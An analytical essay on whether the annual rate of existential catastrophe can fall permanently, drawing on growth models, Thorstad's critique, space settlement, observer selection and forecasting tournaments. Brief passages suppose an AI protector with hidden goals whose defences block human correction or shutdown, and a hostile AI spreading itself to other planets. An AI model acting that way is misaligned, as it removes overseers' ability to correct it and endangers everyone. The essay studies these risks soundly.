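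Jones returned to the subject in *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. As Faster, please! summarises it, people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic gain, and even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. This is because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1, which limits how much anyone could gain from further growth. The same property makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buy safety.

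Jones makes an exception for longer lives, since people might rationally accept more risk from AI if it could help them live much longer. This is also a problem for the argument that wealth makes people more careful because they run out of valuable things to buy. A rich society might go on accepting some existential risk if AI kept adding years of healthy life.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considered the cost of prevention. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, should fund safety research. Such a tax would be a concrete example of lowering x, because people would accept less AI in exchange for more safety.

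### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad regards the existential-risk Kuznets curve as the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he does not accept it. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society could consume modestly and still discover how to make a deadly virus. If technology is the source, people's growing willingness to give up consumption is not a strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

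Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad criticised an earlier draft and that their new model withstands his objection. In the new model, better technology directly raises the hazard if people take no further precautions, so the reply answers the objection as stated.

But the dispute then becomes whether β is greater than α, meaning that people can always lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this because survival would otherwise be impossible, but that does not show that the assumption is true. If a small group could copy a dangerous AI model and run it cheaply, wealth would protect a society only if there were effective defences to buy.

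*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a post from a series about the 2020 paper, offers some support for Aschenbrenner's original assumption. Ideas in academic papers do damage only when someone puts them into practice, and a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI and never build them. The post calls this a speculative judgement. The argument is more convincing for AI systems that only a few companies can afford to train than for ones that anybody can copy.

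In *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts also criticise the 2020 formula for the hazard rate as a vast simplification of how the world could affect existential risk. They accept that it might be roughly right, but think the 2020 paper should move an undecided reader only "a bit, but not much" towards its conclusions. The same doubt applies to the 2024 formula, which uses fixed powers of A and x to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured either exponent for existential risk, and the long-run result requires both to stay the same forever.

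### Who pays for safety

A planner who governs the whole world receives all the benefits of its caution, but real governments do not. Preventing an existential catastrophe is a global public good because it protects everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country therefore has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others.

The model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If ten equal countries each contribute a tenth of the hazard and count only the benefits to their own people, each values safety at a tenth of its value to the world. With the example's other numbers unchanged, serious spending on safety begins around year 180 instead of year 100, and the yearly risk peaks at about 0.9 per cent. The chance of lasting survival from year 75 falls from 65 per cent to roughly 10 per cent.

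The hazard still eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year. A constant amount of selfishness therefore makes the cumulative hazard much larger but leaves it finite. A growing number of independent decision-makers would be worse. If that number rose by just half a per cent a year, the benefit each one took into account would shrink fast enough to stop the hazard from falling. This is a serious concern with AI because cheaper, more widely available systems could let more and more actors endanger everyone.

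Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments now spend far too little on existential safety even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They think the wealth effect may be large enough that slower growth would be safer only if policy failed severely and lastingly. The ten-country calculation suggests that ordinary self-interest could cause such a failure.

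In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner similarly conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe from AI justifies substantial investment in AI safety. They also conclude that current global efforts are not enough given the scale and urgency of the risk.

Competition can also discourage caution. A company that moves computing power from building stronger models to making them safe may lose its lead, and a government that restrains its companies may lose a military advantage. Growing wealth need not help, because the prize for winning grows along with the economy. Another car may mean little to a rich person, but a rich country can fear a stronger rival as much as a poor one does. Shulman made this objection in a remark quoted by a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared his first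 draft. He argued that fear of competitors can drive dangerous spending at any level of consumption.

Defenders of the wealth argument can rightly answer that rich countries also have more to lose from a catastrophe, and so more reason to negotiate. But an agreement helps only if rivals keep to it, and wealth may increase the demand for a treaty without making cheating any easier to detect.

### Wealth is slow and the passage is short

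Commenters on the same draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, compared its timescale of centuries with the much shorter one that many people expect for AI. During an 18-month transition to AI that outperforms top human experts, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would become about 3 per cent richer, which would hardly change anyone's willingness to pay for safety.

AI might make the economy grow much faster. In the model, the hazard eventually falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate, so if technology improved by 20 per cent a year, the hazard would fall by 4 per cent a year, halving every 17 years. But before safety spending began, the hazard would also rise ten times as fast. The model's planner adjusts its policy immediately, while a real government may need years to pass a law. If the economy changed greatly in that time, regulation could always lag behind the danger.

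*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also conflicts with the growth models over when to make large sacrifices for safety. In the growth models, a society waits until it is richer. The paper finds that during the passage to advanced AI, a lab that diverts computing power from paying customers to safety research should divert relatively more of it early, because early knowledge protects people from every later and more dangerous model. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the passage, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. That nearly halves the cumulative hazard, but the inputs are as uncertain as those in Gan's main model of the passage.

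The wealth argument could therefore explain why a continuing danger, such as misuse, might shrink over the centuries after the passage, but it gives little reason to expect people to survive the passage itself.

### What one would have to observe

The argument applies to AI only if spending more can make AI safer. Researchers could test this by comparing different generations of AI systems on the same work. If developers used newer methods to make that work safer instead of expanding it, serious failures should become rarer. A steady decline in failures would support the assumption that β is greater than α. If failures became more frequent despite much greater spending on safety, that would cast doubt on the assumption. These failures are only a proxy, because nobody can measure how often existential catastrophes happen.

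If growing wealth drives the rate down, people should also give up a growing share of what AI could provide. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a similar turn towards safety. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because companies can profit from selling cheap solar power, but nobody can charge customers for averting extinction.

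*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Neither the pledge nor the proposal shows that anyone has made the sacrifice. Better evidence would be independently checked safety spending that rose faster than the companies' revenue for many years. Low spending today would not refute the argument, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example people spend nothing on safety until the peak.

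Safety spending would also have to continue under competition. The strongest evidence would be a leading company or country keeping its safety measures while a rival was catching up. If leaders cut those measures whenever their lead narrowed, budget increases made while they were far ahead would be weak evidence about the long run.

Finally, growing wealth can keep driving the rate down only if spending can reduce every part of the AI hazard. In the model, people can bring the hazard as close to zero as they wish if they sacrifice enough. Suppose instead that a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year remained however much they spent, perhaps because nobody could find every hidden copy of a dangerous AI system. The rate would then have a floor, and in the example people might see little sign of it for several centuries.

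## Other ways the rate could fall for good

Growing wealth is only one proposed reason the danger might shrink. Better defences might protect people from each threat, or the supply of dangerous inventions might run out. Advanced AI might prevent catastrophes, and humanity might spread so widely that no single disaster could reach everyone. To meet the falling-rate standard, these mechanisms would have to keep lowering the rate rather than reduce it once to a low level.

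### Shulman's list of protections

The best-known list of such mechanisms is in Carl Shulman's 2022 comment on the EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. He gives seven reasons to expect the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Rich and technically advanced societies could withstand any natural disaster. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilising equipment could stop dangerous germs everywhere. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter after it. Communities that made most of what they needed locally could rebuild after a collapse. The remaining three are settlements in space, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and stable policies that AI systems could enforce for billions of years.

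Each of the first four would probably produce one large drop. Once every building has air filters and germ detectors, people cannot get the same benefit by installing them again. After that, the risk from germs keeps falling only if defenders keep improving faster than attackers.

A defence against one threat leaves the others in place. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, split equally among five threats. If technology makes four of them a thousand times less likely, the total is still just over 0.02 per cent, nearly all of it from the fifth.

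Some defences create new dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of equipment for deflecting asteroids, which could also steer one towards the Earth. Miners and armies would probably want to use it, and he cites Ord's view that these uses make the equipment more dangerous than the asteroids. Thorstad also points out that people think existential risk is high now because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

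Shulman's list only partly answers this, because it describes defences that seem possible but does not show that they will arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop.

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a robustly safe state, and believes Ord agrees. Even a 50 per cent chance of reaching one would give humanity about a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, while surviving that long is practically impossible at the Stern Review's constant rate. Shulman therefore argues that anyone who expects a short future must be more than 99 per cent confident that no safe state is coming.

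That argument is a good reason to expect humanity to have a long future on average, but not a good reason to lift emergency measures, because a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe is far above any total risk a government is likely to accept.

### Running out of dangerous inventions

The laws of nature may allow only a limited number of technologies that could destroy humanity. If so, people will eventually find them all if they keep inventing.

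Suppose 20 such inventions remain. Each year people have a 1 per cent chance of making any particular one, and each carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe when it arrives. The yearly risk starts at 0.4 per cent and falls on average by 1 per cent of its value each year as fewer inventions remain. The chance of surviving all 20 is about 67 per cent. The yearly risk keeps falling and adds up to a finite total, even if people never become wiser.

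A suspected danger may also turn out not to exist. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall points out that nobody knows whether superintelligent AI is possible. Whether it is possible does not change from year to year, so humanity runs that risk only once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it is impossible, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance that its arrival kills everyone, the one-time risk is 8 per cent.

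But the stock of dangerous inventions may not be limited. Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world keeps giving people more power to improve it and to damage it. He sees this as a recurring challenge, and his examples include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, geoengineering and superintelligence. If one discovery tends to make several others possible, the number of dangerous inventions within reach could grow for a very long time.

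Even if the stock of inventions is limited, using it up would remove only the step risk of making new ones. People would still know how to make the old ones, so the state risk of misuse would remain. If each of the 20 inventions left behind a yearly risk of one in 100,000, the annual rate would stop falling at 0.02 per cent. At that rate, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within about 3,500 years.

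Exhaustion is more promising when combined with protective technology. If no new threats appeared, defenders could spend centuries improving their protection against the old ones, and the floor could fall too.

### AI as a protector

Advanced AI could lower the rate sharply because it might act against many threats at once. A system that monitored laboratories, data centres and weapons could detect and stop preparations for a catastrophe, even one of a kind nobody had thought of when the system was built. It could also keep a protective policy in place for much longer than any human institution has lasted. Shulman's example is a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction, enforced by the same AI police for billions of years.

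Political reform alone seems unlikely to achieve as much. Several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so Thorstad calculates that reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to them if all countries acted as one. He thinks this would help, but far too little to explain the enormous drop in risk that the time of perils hypothesis requires.

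Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it settles into some stable state. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and the yearly chance of establishing an order that ends all further risk is 0.5 per cent. One of the two must eventually happen, and the protective order has an 83 per cent chance of coming first. If it does, the yearly risk would stay at 0.1 per cent until the order was established, then drop to zero at once.

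A permanent dictatorship could be just as stable as a good order, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe. If one in five possible stable orders were of this kind, the chance of a good outcome in the example would fall from 83 to 67 per cent.

The protector could make several kinds of mistake permanent. Its developers might define wrongly what it should prevent, so that it blocked harmless changes or allowed slow damage that it did not classify as a catastrophe. A small group that controlled the system could use its surveillance to crush all opposition. Or the system might have hidden goals of its own. In each case people would want to change it or switch it off. But an effective protector needs defences against anyone who would disable it in order to cause a catastrophe, and those defences could also stop people who were trying to correct it.

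Setting up a permanent protector is therefore a step risk. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of going irreversibly wrong and otherwise ends a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. Without the protector, humanity would face the same total risk over about 105 years. Someone who looks a thousand years ahead should therefore accept the protector, but not someone who cares only about the next century.

Accepting it does not mean hurrying, because further testing may lower the 10 per cent risk by more than the wait adds.

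A good protector could still fail later, and if its chance of failing disastrously stayed constant from year to year, the annual risk could not fall below that chance. For the rate to keep falling, the protector would have to keep becoming less likely to fail.

Eubanks explains why this may be hard. He distinguishes surviving by being many from surviving by being smart, and a single protector must rely on being smart. In his example, an environment seems safe on every odd-numbered turn but is deadly on turn 999. Among many varied copies, some will happen to sit out that turn, and their descendants will carry on. A single system has to work out this danger in advance, along with every later and more complicated one.

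The system may have to alter itself to become that good at prediction. Eubanks argues that self-modification causes problems, and illustrates them with Alan Turing's halting problem, the result that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The system may likewise have no general way to prove that its altered version will keep protecting people. It might avoid this problem by making only changes it can check, though that could limit how much it improves.

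Thorstad has not directly answered the case for an AI protector. In *High risk, low reward*, he sets it aside in a footnote because it raises conceptual and empirical questions that he thinks are too difficult to settle in one paper. His closest published argument is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which disputes that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that its leading defenders, David Chalmers and Bostrom, have not overcome the reasons for doubt.

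This objection mostly concerns how soon a protector could be built. A slower kind of progress might still produce one, and policing laboratories may not require a mind so far beyond ours. But if the present danger is high, humanity may not survive the wait. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the figure Thorstad uses for illustration, humanity has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving the five centuries it might take to build the protector.

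Thorstad's critics think the omission matters a great deal. Rendall argues that a benign superintelligence without rivals might permanently remove the other existential risks, and that this does not seem wildly unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, published in December 2025, also relies on a future state with almost no risk. These replies show that Thorstad's conclusion depends on such an outcome being very unlikely. They do not explain how to build a protector that stays reliable for millions of years, so they do not support a claim that the danger has already ended.

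### Settlements that fail independently

Spreading out is the only one of these mechanisms that mathematicians have proved can make lasting survival possible under stated conditions. Suppose each copy of something has a chance μ of being lost in a given period, losses are independent, and survivors quickly replace lost copies. The chance of losing all N copies in the same period is then μ^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows.

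In Eubanks's example, one extra backup is made each year, and each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being lost in any year. The original still has a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the danger comes at the beginning. If the original survives to the start of year ten, when there are ten copies, its chance of lasting forever is 99.8 per cent.

The number of copies can grow much more slowly than this. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) proved in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that it need only grow with the logarithm of time. If N = log_a(t), where t is the time elapsed, lasting survival is possible whenever a is less than 1/μ. If the number of copies grows too slowly to meet this condition, the total risk becomes infinite again.

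Suppose each human settlement has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any century. In the table, humanity begins with two settlements and adds one at a time. The wait before the next addition doubles each time on one schedule and grows tenfold on the other.

| Settlements | Chance of losing all in a century | Centuries at this number, doubling | Hazard added | Centuries at this number, tenfold | Hazard added |
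|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% | 10 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4 | 0.04% | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8 | 0.008% | 1,000 | 1% |

On the doubling schedule, the additions shrink quickly, so humanity has a 98.8 per cent chance of lasting forever. Humanity would need only 15 settlements after a million years and 25 after a billion. On the tenfold schedule, every stage adds another 1 per cent, so the total grows without limit and the chance of lasting forever is zero, even though the yearly risk keeps falling.

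These results assume that settlements fail independently. If there were also a 0.1 per cent chance each century that one event destroys every settlement at once, humanity's chance of lasting a million years on the doubling schedule would fall from 98.8 per cent to about one in 22,000. More settlements would hardly help, because with only three the shared danger is already as large as the danger that all of them fail separately.

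Hostile AI could easily be a shared danger of this kind. Settlements might run copies of the same AI system, and a hidden flaw in one would then be in all of them. A hostile system could also send itself to other planets as data, or build spacecraft to attack them. Sandberg and Armstrong expect causes that affect all copies alike to dominate in practice.

Partial dependence does less harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fixed share of the copies always survive or perish together. If that share is half, eight settlements are as safe as five fully independent ones, so humanity can compensate by building more. They also consider faults in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, and suggest running several independent systems for that job.

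Their model assumes that replacement is much faster than destruction. That is reasonable for computer files, but a new settlement on Mars might take generations to become self-sufficient. And one surviving settlement protects humanity's prospects only if its people can eventually rebuild what the others lost.

### Thorstad's objection to settling space

Thorstad accepts that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six, so removing the natural risk would make almost no difference to the total. Most of Ord's estimate comes from AI and engineered diseases, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would defeat an AI in control of the whole Earth.

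He grants that settlements many light years apart might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, as the astronomer Ćirković has argued. But it will be many millennia before people live that far apart, and at a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting even two thousand years.

Rendall replied in April 2024 with *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Ord had written that unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Rendall answers that a hostile message can do harm only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity, and would cut off contact. They might use their own superintelligent AI to keep hostile messages out. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive this way for humanity to have a long future.

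Readers of the post pointed out that a hostile AI could send a weapon instead of a message. A probe is much easier to send than a colony, and a settlement on an inhospitable planet would be easier to destroy than people on Earth. Rendall thought such an attack unlikely because the AI would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers across the solar system. One reader replied that an AI that wanted all available matter for computing power would have such a motive.

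Thorstad has the stronger argument within the solar system. The mathematics requires settlements to be independent, and ten settlements that depend on Earth for machine parts and can be reached in a few years are not. Rendall's argument is stronger for more distant settlements, but it is also harder to survive long enough to reach them.

Settlement could also add new dangers. Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres have warned that it could lead to wars between worlds. Rendall replies that great distances would make wars harder to fight and leave less to fight about. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

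*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that more settlements are not always safer, because some catastrophes could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Its examples are self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state). If any settlement could start such a catastrophe, every new one would add to the danger.

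Suppose that, in the earlier example, each settlement also has a one in a million chance per century of causing a disaster that destroys them all. Each new settlement still cuts the chance that they all fail separately tenfold, but it adds to the shared danger. The combined risk is lowest with six settlements, at about seven in a million per century, and a seventh would raise it slightly. With six, humanity would have a 93 per cent chance of lasting another million years, but almost none of lasting a billion.

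In the discussion of *Interstellar travel*, one reader said that probes leaving in opposite directions at close to the speed of light could permanently reduce extinction risk to zero, even if a disaster destroyed most of what humanity had built. A disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch slower probes, unless the expansion of the universe had carried them out of reach. Another reader thought a galaxy-wide catastrophe would be possible only if physicists were deeply wrong about the laws of nature, which makes it a small risk rather than a likely outcome.

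JordanStone's own remedy was an extremely widespread and effective system of government. In the follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) acknowledges that the first post left the solutions very open. If distant settlements shared a government, its failure could harm them all, so it would have to prevent more shared disasters than it caused.

Different observations would count against each of the four mechanisms.

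| Mechanism | Shape of the fall | Main assumption | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology | A drop for each threat, then a floor unless defences keep improving | Every serious threat has an effective defence | New attacks repeatedly defeat defences already in use |
| Limited stock of dangerous inventions | A continuing fall in the risk from new inventions, with a floor set by misuse of old ones | Science eventually stops revealing new dangers | Dangerous inventions keep arriving as often as before |
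| AI as a protector | A sharp drop, then a floor set by the protector's own failures unless it keeps improving | The protector is aligned, and nobody can abuse it | It misses serious threats, or its controllers exempt themselves from its rules |
| Independent settlements | A continuing fall as their number grows, stopping at any constant shared hazard | Settlements fail separately, and survivors replace those that are lost | One fault spreads to several settlements, or they cannot survive without Earth |

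## Telling a falling rate from a merely low one

Nobody can observe the hazard rate directly. An official deciding whether AI has become safe can count the years without a catastrophe, ask forecasters, study smaller failures, and check whether the things that should lower the risk are working. Some of this evidence helps show whether the rate is low, some helps show whether it will keep falling, and some does neither.

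### Quiet years

Suppose 30 years pass without an AI catastrophe. Under the statistical rule of three, after n years without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that a constant yearly failure rate is below about 3/n, which in this case is about 10 per cent. The rule works because, at a constant rate h, the chance of n years without a failure is e^(−hn), which drops to 5 per cent when hn is about 3.

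Thirty quiet years therefore rule out only rates above about 10 per cent a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000. If the official wants to keep the total risk over some period to 10 per cent, showing that the rate is low enough would take about 28 times as long as the period.

Another method, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an estimate instead of a limit. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance of catastrophe, from zero to 100 per cent, as equally likely. After n quiet years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is then 1/(n + 2), and the chance of m more quiet years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

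| Quiet years so far | Constant rates ruled out | Laplace's estimate for next year | Chance of 1,000 more quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% | 8% | 1% |
| 30 | above 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | above 3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 0.003% | 97% |

Laplace's estimate falls every year, roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of lasting survival. As in Ord's example of a constant but unknown rate, the estimate falls while the rate itself stays the same. Similarly, a gambler who sees a coin land heads 30 times in a row becomes surer that it is biased, but the coin has not changed.

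A starting assumption that allows yearly rates up to 100 per cent is very pessimistic. Ord's example allows only rates up to 1 per cent, which makes the chance of 1,000 more years 10 per cent at the start and 11 per cent after 30 quiet years. Nearly all of the improvement over the pessimistic case therefore comes from the milder assumption.

Quiet years are even less useful for distinguishing a falling rate from a flat one. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the hazard rate will stay at 0.1 per cent a year for ever or that it will start there and fall by 5 per cent a year. The chance of 30 quiet years is 97.0 per cent if the rate is flat and 98.5 per cent if it is falling, so after 30 quiet years the official should put the chance that it is falling at 50.4 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 quiet years.

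The result also depends on when one starts counting. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on predicting the collapse of societies, describes an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If we are living at a random moment in humanity's history, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are not in the first or last fortieth of it. The species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott concluded with 95 per cent confidence that it would last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million. If we had lived with dangerous AI for 30 years, the same reasoning would give a range from about nine months to 1,170 years. For AI, the count should start when dangerous AI appears, because surviving the Stone Age is not evidence that we will survive a new technology.

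Even the shorter count may not have begun. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. If so, the years without a catastrophe before the report are no evidence about how well people can control systems capable of causing that loss.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

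Because nobody would be left to record human extinction, everyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and they disagree about how much it matters.

Suppose the hazard rate is either 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, with even odds. The chance of surviving 30 years is 22 per cent at the higher rate and 97 per cent at the lower. After surviving that long, someone who treats survival like any other evidence should be 81 per cent confident in the lower rate. Someone else may stay at 50 per cent, on the grounds that only survivors can ask the question and so they were bound to find themselves alive. The first view seems more reasonable for people who were already alive when the 30 years began, since they could have died. This objection to counting survival as evidence also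 applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers, since people living under a permanent dystopia would know that one had happened.

In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to avoid the problem by using the age of the Earth instead of its survival. They argued that if catastrophes often destroyed planets, almost all intelligent civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Because the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded that such catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years.

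In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent rejects the argument. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early. Frequent catastrophes would make inhabited planets rarer without making the remaining ones older. The argument would work only if the same catastrophes could also prevent planets from forming, which asteroid impacts cannot do.

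Kent also objects to how Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the yearly chance of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth is at most one in a trillion. They combined their own limit with a physics paper's estimate that accelerators are at least a thousand times less dangerous than natural events. On more cautious assumptions, the same paper supports only a factor of ten. Kent points out that nobody had shown those assumptions to be wrong with anything like the certainty that one in a trillion requires.

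The same problem will arise with very low estimates of the AI hazard. Suppose an assessor calculates a rate of one in a billion a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true rate is 0.1 per cent a year. The official should then use a rate of about one in 100,000 a year, almost all of which comes from the possible mistake. The extremely low rates that MichaelA's version of existential security requires are therefore hard to establish, however good the calculation looks.

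The doomsday argument also relies on observer selection. According to this argument, if humanity lasts long enough to have a million times as many people as have lived so far, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for us to be among the first, so someone who began with even odds that humanity would last that long should cut the chance to about one in a million. If the argument is right, it is strong evidence against our world meeting the falling-rate standard, because a world that met it would probably have a very long future.

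Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, show how much this depends on one's starting assumptions. If the universe contains many civilisations, our early position suggests that most of them die young, which is bad news for us, but it isn't evidence about our own in particular. If we start by assuming that every proportion of long-lived civilisations is equally likely, our chance of being one of them is about 7 per cent, instead of one in a million.

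They then suppose that half of all civilisations survive each threat, and that nobody knows how many threats there are. Two ways of describing this uncertainty start with almost the same chance of long survival. Once we account for our early position, the chance is about 2 per cent under the first and about four in a million under the second, because the second gives more weight to the possibility of a very large number of threats. If we instead treat ourselves as a random choice from all the people who might have existed, the doomsday argument has no effect. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to accept this assumption. An official cannot use the doomsday argument to decide whether to lift a restriction, because its result depends so heavily on such assumptions.

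### Forecasts of the rate

Forecasters can consider dangers that have not yet arrived. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology and other relevant fields. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

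*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, converts the forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 into constant yearly rates. Among people who didn't answer zero, the 5th percentile is about 1 in 80 million a year and the 95th is about 0.6 per cent, nearly half a million times higher.

Averaging does not solve this, because an official could reach either verdict on the low-rate standard by choosing a different average. Keeping the total risk over a thousand years to 10 per cent requires an annual rate of at most 1 in 9,500. The median forecast, about 1 in 7,750, is slightly above that limit, and the mean, about 1 in 830, is far above it. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answers, is about 1 in 18,000, which is below the limit.

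Past accuracy does not show which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate about the next three years, it would not necessarily be right about 2100.

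Separate rates for different periods can show whether the danger is falling, which a single rate for the whole century cannot. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) calculates such rates from the tournament's pandemic forecasts. The specialists gave a 1.22 per cent chance that a genetically engineered germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 10.25 per cent by 2100. Their forecasts imply that the chance of avoiding such a pandemic drops from 98.78 per cent in 2030 to 92 per cent in 2050, a yearly risk of about 0.35 per cent over those 20 years. The same calculation gives 0.18 per cent a year before 2030 and 0.05 per cent after 2050.

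These rates rise and then fall, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. But they are 2022 forecasts from only 14 specialists, and most of the pandemics they cover would not be existential. Clancy calls them weak evidence because most of the changes between periods are much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters.

Part of the fall also has nothing to do with safety, because a forecast for 2100 includes the possibility that humanity has already died out, or that AI has so transformed society that engineered pandemics no longer happen. Clancy corrected for this by assuming that such pandemics would be impossible in either case. The correction raises the specialists' rate after 2050 from 0.05 to 0.13 per cent, which is about a third of the rate in the previous two decades instead of a seventh.

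In Clancy's attempt to represent the most worried specialists, the yearly risk starts at about 0.75 per cent, falls to 0.34 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and then rises again to 0.64 per cent. These specialists thus do not seem to expect the danger to pass. Clancy's main model does not use the fall after 2050 either. Once the dangerous period begins, the risk stays constant unless civilisation changes fundamentally.

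The tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median forecast of its probability was 0.01 per cent by 2030, 0.73 per cent by 2050 and 2.13 per cent by 2100. The AI specialists' median forecasts for the same dates were 0.35, 5 and 12 per cent. Clancy's method converts these cumulative probabilities into yearly rates.

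| Forecast | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters (2022) | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic, specialists (2022) | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters (2022) | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists (2022) | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

In the AI specialists' forecasts, the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe falls by about a third after 2050, but the forecasts end too early to show whether it keeps falling. If the rate then stays at 0.15 per cent, the chance of such a catastrophe in the thousand years after 2100 is about 78 per cent. If it keeps falling at the same pace, halving about every 55 years, the chance is about 8 per cent.

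The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, in which experts and superforecasters thought that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event need not be existential, and a probability for a single date cannot show whether the annual rate is falling.

A 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute looked further ahead. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's post on the project, reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 per cent for the concerned group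 and 30 per cent for the sceptics. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

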